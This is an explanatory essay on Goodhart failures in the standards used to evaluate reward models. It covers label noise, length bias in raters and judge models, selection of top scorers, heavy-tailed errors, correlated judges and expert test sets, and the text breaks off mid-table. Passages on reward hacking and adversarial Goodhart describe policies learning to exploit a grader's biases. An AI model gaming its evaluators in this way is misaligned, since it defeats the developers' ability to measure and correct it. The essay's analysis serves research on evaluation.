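# Goodhart failures in the standards used to evaluate reward models

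## What are reward models judged against, and what are the four Goodhart failures?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number rating how good the answer is. Developers train reward models because no team of people could read every answer a language model produces during training. Reward models make mistakes, so researchers check them against a standard they trust more, which may be the choices of human raters, a test set that specialists put together, or the judgments of another language model.

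The standard used to judge a reward model is, like the reward model itself, a proxy for what the people behind a system want from it. No dataset contains that intent. Datasets contain choices, rankings and grades that people produced in a few minutes, shaped by their habits. Goodhart's law therefore applies to the standard too. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

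### From comparisons to a score

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to raise the scores. The language model in this last step is called the policy.

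The preferences come in pairs. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The scorer is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r for each answer. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two such numbers into a probability that answer A wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

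Equal scores give the chosen answer a 50% probability of beating the rejected one, and a 2-point lead gives it about 88%. Training then adjusts the scorer to minimize −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over all the pairs. When the chosen answer leads by 2 points, that loss is about 0.13. When it trails by 2 points, the loss is about 2.13, and training makes a large adjustment to the scorer. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change either.

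The loss depends only on which answer annotators picked. If they picked the longer answer because it was longer, rewarding length lowers the loss just as rewarding accuracy does.

Developers use a trained reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the scores to train the policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the usual objective as the expected score minus a penalty that grows as the policy's answers drift away from those of a reference model. A coefficient sets how much drift the developer will accept for a given gain in score.

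The basic measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, which *RMGAP* (2026), a reward model benchmark, defines as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Random guessing scores 50%. *RMGAP* also reports best-of-N accuracy, which requires the preferred answer to outscore every alternative. A new reward model is typically run on several benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists five, including PPE Preference, with 16,038 preference pairs, and RewardBench 2, with 1,865 items, most of which involve picking the best of four answers. A high score on any of them means that the reward model agrees with the benchmark's standard, but it doesn't show that the standard matches what anyone intended.

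### Three kinds of standard

Human labels are the oldest standard for judging reward models. *DualEval* (2026), a paper on ranking language models, took prompts for which people had compared two answers, dropped the ties, and treated the answer people preferred as the correct one. It then counted how often each of two reward models picked that answer. On 376 general-purpose pairs, a proprietary reward model picked it 74.2% of the time and a public one 59.6%. On 120 mathematics pairs, the figures were 87.5% and 70.8%.

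Researchers use experts to build test sets for specialist work. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started with legal questions that had reference answers, and annotators with legal training wrote a rubric (a list of grading criteria) for them. Around 30 language models then wrote candidate answers. Fixed rules scored the answers where the task allowed it, and a proprietary language model scored the rest against the rubric. The researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10%, had a human annotator judge every pair, and discarded those where the annotator disagreed with the automatic preference. This left 1,331 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 38 models, agreed with the benchmark's preference on 86.85% of them.

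The newest kind of standard uses judge models, which are language models instructed to score or compare outputs. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) needed preferences over whole trajectories, the long records of an AI agent's messages and tool calls. Three judge models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median became its score. A review pass handled cases where the judges differed by two or more points, and the researchers discarded whatever stayed ambiguous. Another judge pass then compared each finished pair directly. Finally, people audited 291 pairs. Two annotators agreed well, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the type of task. Kappa here measures how well the annotators agreed with each other, not how often they agreed with the judges.

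These categories overlap. People checked a sample of the set made by a judge model, and a language model did much of the scoring behind the legal expert set. A standard attributed to experts can therefore have the flaws of judge models.

### The gap that a reward model test cannot see

Put in order, the chain runs from intent to the standard, from the standard to the reward model, and from the reward model to the policy. The survey by Wang and colleagues defines a "proxy gap" as the value of an output under the true objective minus its value under the proxy reward. Putting the standard's verdict in the middle splits that gap into two pieces:

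intent − reward = (intent − standard) + (standard − reward)

Pairwise accuracy concerns only the second bracket, as does much of the experimental work on Goodhart's law in this field. The best-known paper of this kind, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used one large reward model in place of human raters. It trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, then measured how the large model's score changed under heavy optimization against the small ones. The large model was the gold standard, the thing a study treats as the truth, so the first bracket was zero by construction.

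They acknowledge this in their limitations, where they list a second source of overoptimization that their setting does not capture, the mismatch between the ground-truth labels and "the actual human intent". They say this mismatch ranges from the mundane to the philosophically fraught. Their mundane example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people watching approved and the labels recorded their approval, so a reward model that matched those labels perfectly would have rewarded the hand for only appearing to grasp the ball.

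Measuring the first bracket requires another standard. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that no ground truth exists independent of the method of evaluation, since each method is itself a definition of quality. They therefore created the quality differences themselves. They told a language model to write legal work at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate), then tested whether practicing lawyers could recover the order. This still assumes that the instructions produced the intended differences, but it lets researchers change one feature of an answer and see how raters respond.

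### A rater who likes long answers

Yang and colleagues changed the answers' lengths because the longer answer was also the one at the higher quality level in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so the lawyers could have been responding to either length or quality. They kept the excellent answers and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. For example, a 700-word answer paired with a 1,000-word excellent one would grow to about 1,300 words. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs and preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

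If we assume that flipping the length flips only the effect of length, about two thirds of the lawyers' original above-chance preference was due to length and one third to everything else, though the uncertainty around that split is wide. More importantly, Yang and colleagues point out that length can be useful in legal work, where covering the edge cases takes words, and that the rewritten answers may have got better as well as longer. I read the result as showing that length influences expert raters a lot, but how much of that influence is bias remains unsettled.

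The preference for longer answers looks weaker, or at least less even, in other data. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. In Huang and colleagues' legal expert set, chosen answers are a third longer on average (642.6 against 482.0). Judge models also favor longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical evaluation, compared answers to the same question under the same judge. It found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one task and up to 3 places better on another.

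All four Goodhart failures can occur with a single rater who grades answers partly on quality and partly on length. This rater is honest and mostly competent, but gives a few extra points to answers that look substantial.

### The four failures

Garrabrant first proposed the four categories, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave simple models of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In these models, a "regulator" has a goal G, which assigns a true value to every possible state of the world. The regulator cannot see G, so it uses a measure M and keeps only the states where M is at least some threshold c. A higher c makes the selection stricter. Here the states are answers, G is how well an answer serves intent, and M is the rater's grade.

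**Regressional Goodhart** needs nothing more than noise. The model is M = G + noise. Suppose that length varies for reasons unrelated to quality, because some writers ramble and others don't. Answers with top grades will then tend to be good, and they will also tend to be long-winded, since both things helped them over the threshold. Gao and colleagues give the exact discount for the case where quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves. With both averages set to zero, it is

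expected G, given M = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

If the variance of quality is three times the variance of the length bonus, an answer with a grade of 4 has an expected quality of 3. Choosing answers with higher grades still improves quality on average, but by less than the increase in grade.

However, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which the benefit of harder selection depends on the tails, meaning how often extreme values occur. Harder selection helps while extreme quality is more common than extreme error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, it stops helping, and in the worst cases it lowers the expected value of the goal. A rater that gives longer answers a bonus with no upper limit has this problem when an occasional answer runs to 50,000 words.

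**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those where anyone checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the measure was always a simplification, and its error is small in ordinary cases but grows outside them. In the other, the relationship itself changes at some point: G = M + x up to a boundary a, and G = M + y beyond it. Suppose our rater learned to favor length on answers of 100 to 400 words, where the longer ones did cover more. Strong selection brings in answers of 3,000 words, where the extra text is repetition. Quality can then fall while the grade rises, which cannot happen in the bell-curve version of the noise story. Gao and colleagues also illustrate this failure with answer length, and report having seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

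**Causal Goodhart** involves an intervention. In the two failures above, the regulator only chooses among answers that already exist. Here the regulator changes what produces the grade, and does so by a route that bypasses quality. Manheim and Garrabrant draw three versions, and each has a counterpart with our rater:

- *Intermediary.* Good answers cover more points, covering more points makes them longer, and length raises the grade. If an editor now tells every writer to hit 1,000 words, the length no longer carries any information about coverage.
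- *Shared cause.* Well-informed writers produce answers that are both better and longer. Give every writer the same excellent briefing, and the answers may all improve, but the remaining differences in length say little about which is best.
- *Metric manipulation.* Somebody changes the grade in the record and leaves the answer alone.

The shared-cause version shows that a causal failure can leave everyone better off than before and still make the measure unusable afterwards. Gao and colleagues use the term "causal Goodhart" more loosely, as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. In their example, informativeness increases both length and quality, and the optimizer selects on length. Under the stricter 2018 definition, selection alone would not count as causal Goodhart. The stricter definition is more useful for standards because it distinguishes choosing among existing outputs from training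 a model to produce new ones.

**Adversarial Goodhart** involves a second party with a different goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the regulator's measure is M = G + X, where X is the error, and the agent, who knows this, selects for the product of X and the agent's own goal. For example, a writer who wants to advertise a product and knows that the rater favors length could put the advertising in the long answers and leave it out of the short ones. The rater then keeps the answers with high grades, many of which earned them through length, and so keeps the advertising too. If the error averages zero, the agent's selection rule is uncorrelated with the agent's goal across all the answers, and the correlation appears only among those the rater keeps.

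The category also covers incentives. If the rater pays writers according to their grades, the writers will partly aim for the grade itself and may start padding. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cases cobra effects, after a (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The category therefore includes both people who scheme to exploit the grading and people who merely notice what earns a higher grade. Gao and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and they did not expect the models they used in 2022 to be capable of it.

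The four failures often occur together. A single padded answer may get its grade partly through luck, partly because its length is outside the tested range, and partly because its writer knew how the rater grades.

### How pressure reaches a standard

Goodhart failures in a standard matter only when the standard is used for selection or training, which happens in three ways.

The simplest case is choosing among reward models by score. Suppose the rater who favors length judged 100 pairs and picked the worse answer in 20 of them because it was longer. A reward model that tracks intent perfectly scores 80%, while one that has copied the rater's bias scores 100% and ranks first. Developers do use such rankings to choose reward models, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) partly supports the practice. It reports that its scores are a good guide for best-of-n, but that a good score is necessary and not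 sufficient for reinforcement learning. An earlier benchmark paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. That alone doesn't show that the standard was at fault, since a reward model can also suit one training setup and not another.

Developers also train reward models toward the standards used to evaluate them. This is normal with human labels, where the same kind of comparison is used for training and testing, but it also happens with automatic graders. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that researchers commonly use evaluation metrics to generate training data for reward models and pay little attention to which metrics they use. Wang and colleagues accompany their judge-labeled trajectories with a method for producing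 more as training data. If one judge model labels both the training pairs and the test pairs, its errors are treated as correct in both, so the test cannot expose them.

The longest route goes through the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects the evidence on length bias. Annotators in several data-collection efforts tended to pick the longer answer, reward models learned length as a stand-in for quality, and RLHF then greatly amplified the slight skew in the labels. Judge models can start the same sequence, since a reward signal built on a judge's labels inherits the judge's blind spots, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey. The original rater may never score the policy's answers during training, but a reward model that has learned the rater's bias still pushes the policy toward the answers that bias favors. If the developer then uses the same rater for a final check,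 the rater will like the policy's answers.

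## What does picking the top scorer do when labels are noisy?

The simplest way to optimize against a standard is to pick whatever scores highest on it. For example, a developer might test several reward models and keep the one that scores highest, or use a judge model to choose among four answers. If the standard is noisy, the top score will on average overstate the winner's quality, even if nobody trains anything or tries to fool anyone.

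### What a high score predicts

The discount for regressional Goodhart takes only a few lines to derive. As before, the score M is the goal G plus noise N, and the two are independent and follow bell curves centered at zero. We want the number b that makes b × M the best guess of G. The trick is to choose b so that the leftover part of the goal, G − bM, has no correlation with the score:

Cov(G − bM, M) = Var(G) − b × (Var(G) + Var(N)) = 0

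b = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N))

With bell curves like these, uncorrelated quantities are independent, so the leftover part averages zero at every score. The expected value of the goal at a score of m is therefore b × m.

If the goal has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.5, b is 2/3. A score of 3 then predicts a goal of 2 and 1 point of luck, while a score of 6 predicts a goal of 4 and 2 points of luck. The gap between the score and the predicted goal grows with the score, but a higher score always predicts a higher goal.

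Gao and colleagues used this to test their own results. If regressional Goodhart were the only failure, the gold score would rise whenever the reward model's score rose. In their experiments, the gold score rose and then fell, so either the noise didn't fit these assumptions or some other failure was also present. They also worked out that, under some simplifying assumptions, repeatedly collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model reduces the later decline but doesn't change the regressional shortfall.

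Var(G) in the formula is the variance among the candidates being compared. When the candidates are almost equally good, b is close to zero and the top scorer wins mostly by luck.

### Fifty equal reward models

In the extreme case, all the candidates are equally accurate. If fifty reward models each have a true accuracy of 80% and a developer tests them on 1,000 pairs, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of fifty independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winner scores about 82.8%. The apparent gain of 2.8 points is entirely noise. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

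The inflation is smaller when the models tend to fail on the same test items. An unusually hard set of pairs then lowers all their scores together, so no model gains an advantage. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation is multiplied by √0.5, which reduces it to about 2 points. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that image-recognition models agreed with one another far more than their accuracy alone would imply. They offered this as a reason a famous image benchmark had stayed useful through years of reuse.

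Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* how much the top score was inflated on 14 language model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the sample size, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest value on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

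Among 173 systems compared on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which is about 0.9 points too high. That inflation is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025. None of the 14 benchmarks tests reward models, but the same arithmetic applies to any test that averages scores over a limited number of items, even if the items are kept private. A company adds more inflation of this kind when it tries many private variants on a public leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best one.

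A longer test reduces the inflation, but Xu and colleagues calculate that halving it takes about four times as many tasks, so our fifty reward models would need 4,000 pairs to bring it from 2.8 points down to 1.4. An easier remedy is to choose the winner on one set of items and report its score on another. This split is the core of the procedure that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. Fresh items remove the luck of which pairs were in the test, but if the same raters label them, the labels will still reflect those raters' habits.

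### When a fifth of the labels are wrong

So far the labels have been correct and only the choice of test items has been random. Now suppose that slips of attention flip 20% of the labels. A reward model that matches intent perfectly disagrees with every flipped label and scores 80%. One that matches intent on a share a of the pairs scores

0.8 × a + 0.2 × (1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6 × a

since it agrees with the label when both are right and also when both are wrong. The score still rises with a, so a large enough test puts the reward models in the right order. The noise squeezes the scale, however. Ten points of real difference show up as six, and detecting them takes several times as many pairs.

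Random flips do similarly limited damage in training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons, with simulated noise that made 33.6% of the labels wrong. The relationship the paper found with clean labels kept its shape, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that the noise averages out with more data.

Picking the top scorer can select the worse reward model when raters share the same mistakes. Suppose they all mislabel the same 20% of pairs, perhaps because they all prefer longer answers. A reward model that matches intent 95% of the time, with its errors spread evenly across the pairs, scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95, or 77%. A second model that matches the raters' labels 95% of the time, with its errors also spread evenly, scores 95% but matches intent only 77% of the time. The test therefore ranks the second model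 18 points higher, even though it matches intent 18 points less often. Testing on more pairs would make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

Random errors don't have this effect because a model can't learn to predict them. They do limit the accuracy a model can legitimately reach, so a score above that limit is suspicious. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers compared pieces of AI-generated graphic design, shows how to estimate the limit. On average, 74.1% of the designers' votes went with the majority. A model that got every clear pair right and guessed on the split ones would score 76.7%. The paper treats any accuracy above 78% as a probable sign of leaked test data or faulty labels. That conclusion depends on the designers' preferences on split pairs being random. If they lean slightly but predictably one way, a model could learn that tendency and legitimately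 exceed the limit.

### How often do raters disagree?

Asking the same people twice gives a rough idea of how much error is random. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own past questions, and ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it only slightly better.

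If a share e of the labels are flipped at random in each sitting, two sittings agree on a label with probability (1 − e)² + e². That equals 68% when e is 20%, as in the example above. With only ten people, the estimate is imprecise, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Still, a 20% error rate is plausible for judgments of this kind.

Judge models are also inconsistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly gave judges the same pair of answers under nominally identical conditions and found that the verdict flipped 13.6% of the time on average. For 28% of the questions, the flip rate was above 20%.

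Disagreement between people is more common, and much of it isn't random. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two widely used preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and Cohen's kappa was low, at 0.27 and 0.39. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs. They found that differences over how much detail an answer should give contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while outright errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%.

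A majority vote hides disagreement among raters. If three out of five raters like long answers, the long answer is labeled as better, and a reward model gets no credit for reflecting the other two raters' preferences. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested preferred one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where all the raters agreed.

Sometimes there is no single right label to recover. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers won majority approval. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The study is small and its prompts were meant to divide people, so the 79% figure can't be generalized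 to all preference data. But the formula M = G + N wrongly assumes that each answer to prompts like these has one true value.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a rater's inconsistency can bias labels in one direction. When they dropped the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm judgments, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Part of that figure may be chance, since dropping any group of raters would flip some close votes. But they also report that the inconsistency was systematic, which means that inconsistent raters push labels one way and adding more of them won't cancel the error.

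### A respectable judge that picks badly

A standard can agree with reference labels quite well overall and still be poor at picking the best answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four candidate answers. GPT-5 graded every answer from 0 to 100, and its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the data, which many developers would accept. But selecting GPT-5's top-graded answer captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick. GPT-5 found the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance.

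Most of the agreement between the judge and the reference scores came from differences between prompts, since some prompts get poor answers from every model. These differences accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A developer choosing among four answers to one prompt can use only the other 19%, and the correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.27.

In the first example, the regression formula gave b = 0.67 from a variance of 1 for the goal and 0.5 for the noise. If comparing answers to a single prompt leaves 19% of the goal's variance but all of the noise, b falls to 0.19 / 0.69, or about 0.28, which makes the judge's scores less than half as informative.

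Coarse grading made the problem worse because the judge used only about 20 distinct grades, so two thirds of the comparisons between similar answers ended in a tie. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two answers directly, on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the improvement captured rose from 21% to 61%. However, that set included some easy pairs, and direct comparison did worse than grading in a stricter best-of-four test that accounted for cost. Using a better judge helped more reliably, with GPT-5.2 reaching a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and capturing 69% of the improvement on a smaller sample.

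Easy test items can hide the problem. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that ratings from language models, reward models and judges tracked human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Best-of-n often has to choose between such answers. The 21% in Landesberg's study measures agreement with reference scores that are themselves a proxy, so it doesn't show how close the choices are to what was intended.

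### Why rare, huge errors are worse

In the first example, the conclusion that a higher score is always the better bet depends on the errors following a bell curve. Very large errors are then so rare that a very high score almost has to reflect both quality and luck.

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus noise, each normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the answer scores 10. An even split, with 5 points from each, is about nine million times as likely as 1 point of quality and 9 of noise. If both instead have heavy tails, with the chance of a value x falling off only as 1/x³, the 1–9 split is about 21 times as likely as the even one. A top score then usually comes from one extreme component, which is the noise if the noise has the heavier tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on this effect, describes how a little selection at first improves quality, but stronger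 selection increasingly favors noise.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal value of the selected answers returns to the average before selection as the threshold rises without limit. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without limit.

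The path between those two ends can be unpleasant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a goal that lies between 0 and 1:

- With an exponential error, harder selection stops helping at some point and the expected goal levels off.
- With a power-law error, the correlation between score and goal turns negative among the top scorers, so harder selection gives back some of what milder selection had gained.

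For the power-law case, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. When the overall correlation between score and goal is 0.9, they advise against selecting a smaller group than the top 49%. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%.

Noise that is independent of the goal cannot make the selected answers worse on average than unselected ones, however heavy its tail. Selection can make them worse when the size of the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the noisiest scores, so strong selection picks the worst options. The expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stronger, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

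An accuracy figure averages 1,000 right-or-wrong verdicts, so it cannot have heavy tails, and choosing among reward models by accuracy is the mild case. The risk is greater when a study's gold standard is a reward model whose scores have no limit. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, both small and now old, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text.

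*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids the most severe form of Goodhart failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, because the highest score among n draws rises only slowly as n grows. The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model gives no such guarantee. A policy can raise its average score without limit by producing extreme outputs so rarely that the penalty stays very small.

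### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original post, argues that regressional Goodhart doesn't deserve the name. It uses Garrabrant's example of choosing basketball players by height. The tallest person is probably not the best player, but if taller people are better on average all the way up, height is as good a measure among very tall people as among everyone else. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being good or that a regularity collapses, whereas height was already imperfect and selecting on it hasn't made it worse. The reply would reserve the term for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure. Manheim responded that the 2018 paper had already dealt with or conceded much of this.

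The objection is right when the noise follows a bell curve. The factor b is then the same at every score, so a developer who knows b can discount every result correctly. The post mentions, but sets aside, that selection weakens the correlation among the selected candidates. This happens with any imperfect measure when the range of scores narrows.

The objection fails when the noise is heavy-tailed, because independent noise is then enough to make a relationship that held across ordinary answers collapse at the top. The objection also has less force when the "noise" is a habit that all the raters share, such as a preference for length that has nothing to do with quality. This preference fits the regression formula as well as random error does, but a reward model can learn it, and selection will then favor the reward models that have learned it.

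### What a second standard repairs

If two standards make independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores halves the variance of the noise. In the first example, the variance falls from 0.5 to 0.25, b rises from 0.67 to 0.8, and a score of 3 predicts a goal of 2.4 instead of 2. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that averaging enough independent scores can even reduce the effect of heavy tails.

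A second standard can also expose the copier, but only if the developer uses it correctly. Suppose the new standard is also wrong on 20% of pairs, and its errors are independent of the first standard's.

| | Matches intent | First standard | Second standard | Average of both | Only pairs where both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful reward model | 95% | 77% | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| Copier of the first standard | 77% | 95% | 66% | 81% | 95% |

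On the second standard alone, the faithful model wins by 11 points. Averaging the two scores still puts the copier first because its lead on the first standard is so large. Keeping only the pairs on which both standards agree cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 6%, but the copier still wins because the filter removes most of the pairs that would have exposed it. If a reward model may have learned the quirks of one standard, it is safer to judge it by another.

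All this assumes independent errors, which are hard to find. Human raters and judge models both tend to favor longer answers, for instance, so a judge model would not expose a reward model that had learned this from people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap among judge models. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they carry about as much information as

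n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five.

The more accurate judges shared more of their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right on about 92% of the test pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker judges to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. The three leading models still had a more accurate majority vote than the mixed panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%, so more independence doesn't always make up for less accurate judges.

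*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges whose errors overlapped so much that they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

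## Do expert-built test sets escape the noise?

Using specialists as raters does not eliminate label noise. Their labels should contain fewer mistakes than ordinary annotators' because they know more, but experts disagree with one another more than one might expect. A popular way of making tests harder also fills them with the experts' mistakes.

### How specialists build a test set

The simplest expert set is an exam. A specialist writes a question, an answer and often an explanation, and other specialists review them. Tests of judges and reward models can reuse these answer keys. *BiasScope* (2026) describes JudgeBench as a set of 620 answer pairs, each with one correct answer and one subtly incorrect one. If the key behind a pair is wrong, the label is reversed, and a judge is marked wrong for choosing the better answer.

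Other sets rely on experts to assess answers directly. In *Med-RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models and judges on medical questions, the experts were three general practitioners with four to five years of clinical experience. The paper reports that at least two of them agreed on every answer in a sample. This is weak evidence, because at least two of three people always agree when they choose between two options.

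For open-ended work, experts write grading rules, and OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known example. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and a grader marks it as met or not met. The grader is usually GPT-4.1, a language model, so this expert-built set also depends on a model's judgment.

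In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) used a similar method for law and finance. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 criteria each, weighted from −10 to 10. One criterion deducts points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an automated check looked for criteria that were vague or combined several demands. Finally, an independent expert marked each criterion as valid or not.

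### How often experts agree

That last check produced 93.9% agreement, but applying the criteria to actual answers was harder. On 101 tasks, two experts grading the same answers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, about the same as GPT-4.1's average agreement with them (0.605). Experts can accept a rule such as "explains the main tax risk" and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

Physicians show the same problem on a larger scale. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 physician judgments of 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer and one criterion. Most cases had only two graders, and the graders split on 22.5% of them. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two people guessing at random at that rate would split on about 35%. The physicians agreed more often than chance, but not by a huge margin.

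Physicians also disagree in their ordinary work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% on one type of borderline case.

Removing a few bad graders would not help much. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the HealthBench labels, so few physicians were consistently stricter or more lenient than the others. Dropping the votes of the seven outliers that Borgohain and Mariathas identified lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria explained another 15.8% of the variation. The remaining 81.8% combines real differences between answers with disagreements specific to a case.

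Some of this disagreement comes from the test items. When a prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times those for prompts with no tagged uncertainty. When the medicine was uncertain, the odds were almost unchanged (1.01 times). Physicians apparently have more trouble agreeing when they don't know what the patient meant than when medicine hasn't settled the question. But even missing context accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

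This disagreement contributes to regressional Goodhart, as it does with ordinary raters. It also limits how well anyone can validate an automated grader. Macro F1, a common measure here, averages a grader's performance on "met" and "not met" labels. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against HealthBench's physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical answers, got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement between physicians of 0.569 to 0.730 on such tasks. GPT-4.1 is therefore about as good as another physician at predicting a physician's grade, but these scores don't show whether either grade reflects what patients need.

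### Why harder tests contain more wrong keys

Test makers want items that current models can't solve. The direct way to get them is to run some models on every candidate item and keep only the items they fail. But a model also fails an item when it gives the right answer and the answer key is wrong.

Suppose that 5% of the keys are wrong. A model is marked wrong on 20% of the sound items and on 95% of those with a wrong key. Out of 1,000 items, it fails 190 of the 950 sound ones and 47.5 of the 50 faulty ones. If the makers keep only the failures, the share with wrong keys is

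47.5 / (190 + 47.5) = 20%

The filter has turned a 5% error rate into a 20% one without anyone making a new mistake. A stronger model makes this worse, because it fails fewer of the sound items:

| Sound items the model fails | Wrong keys among the items kept |
|---|---|
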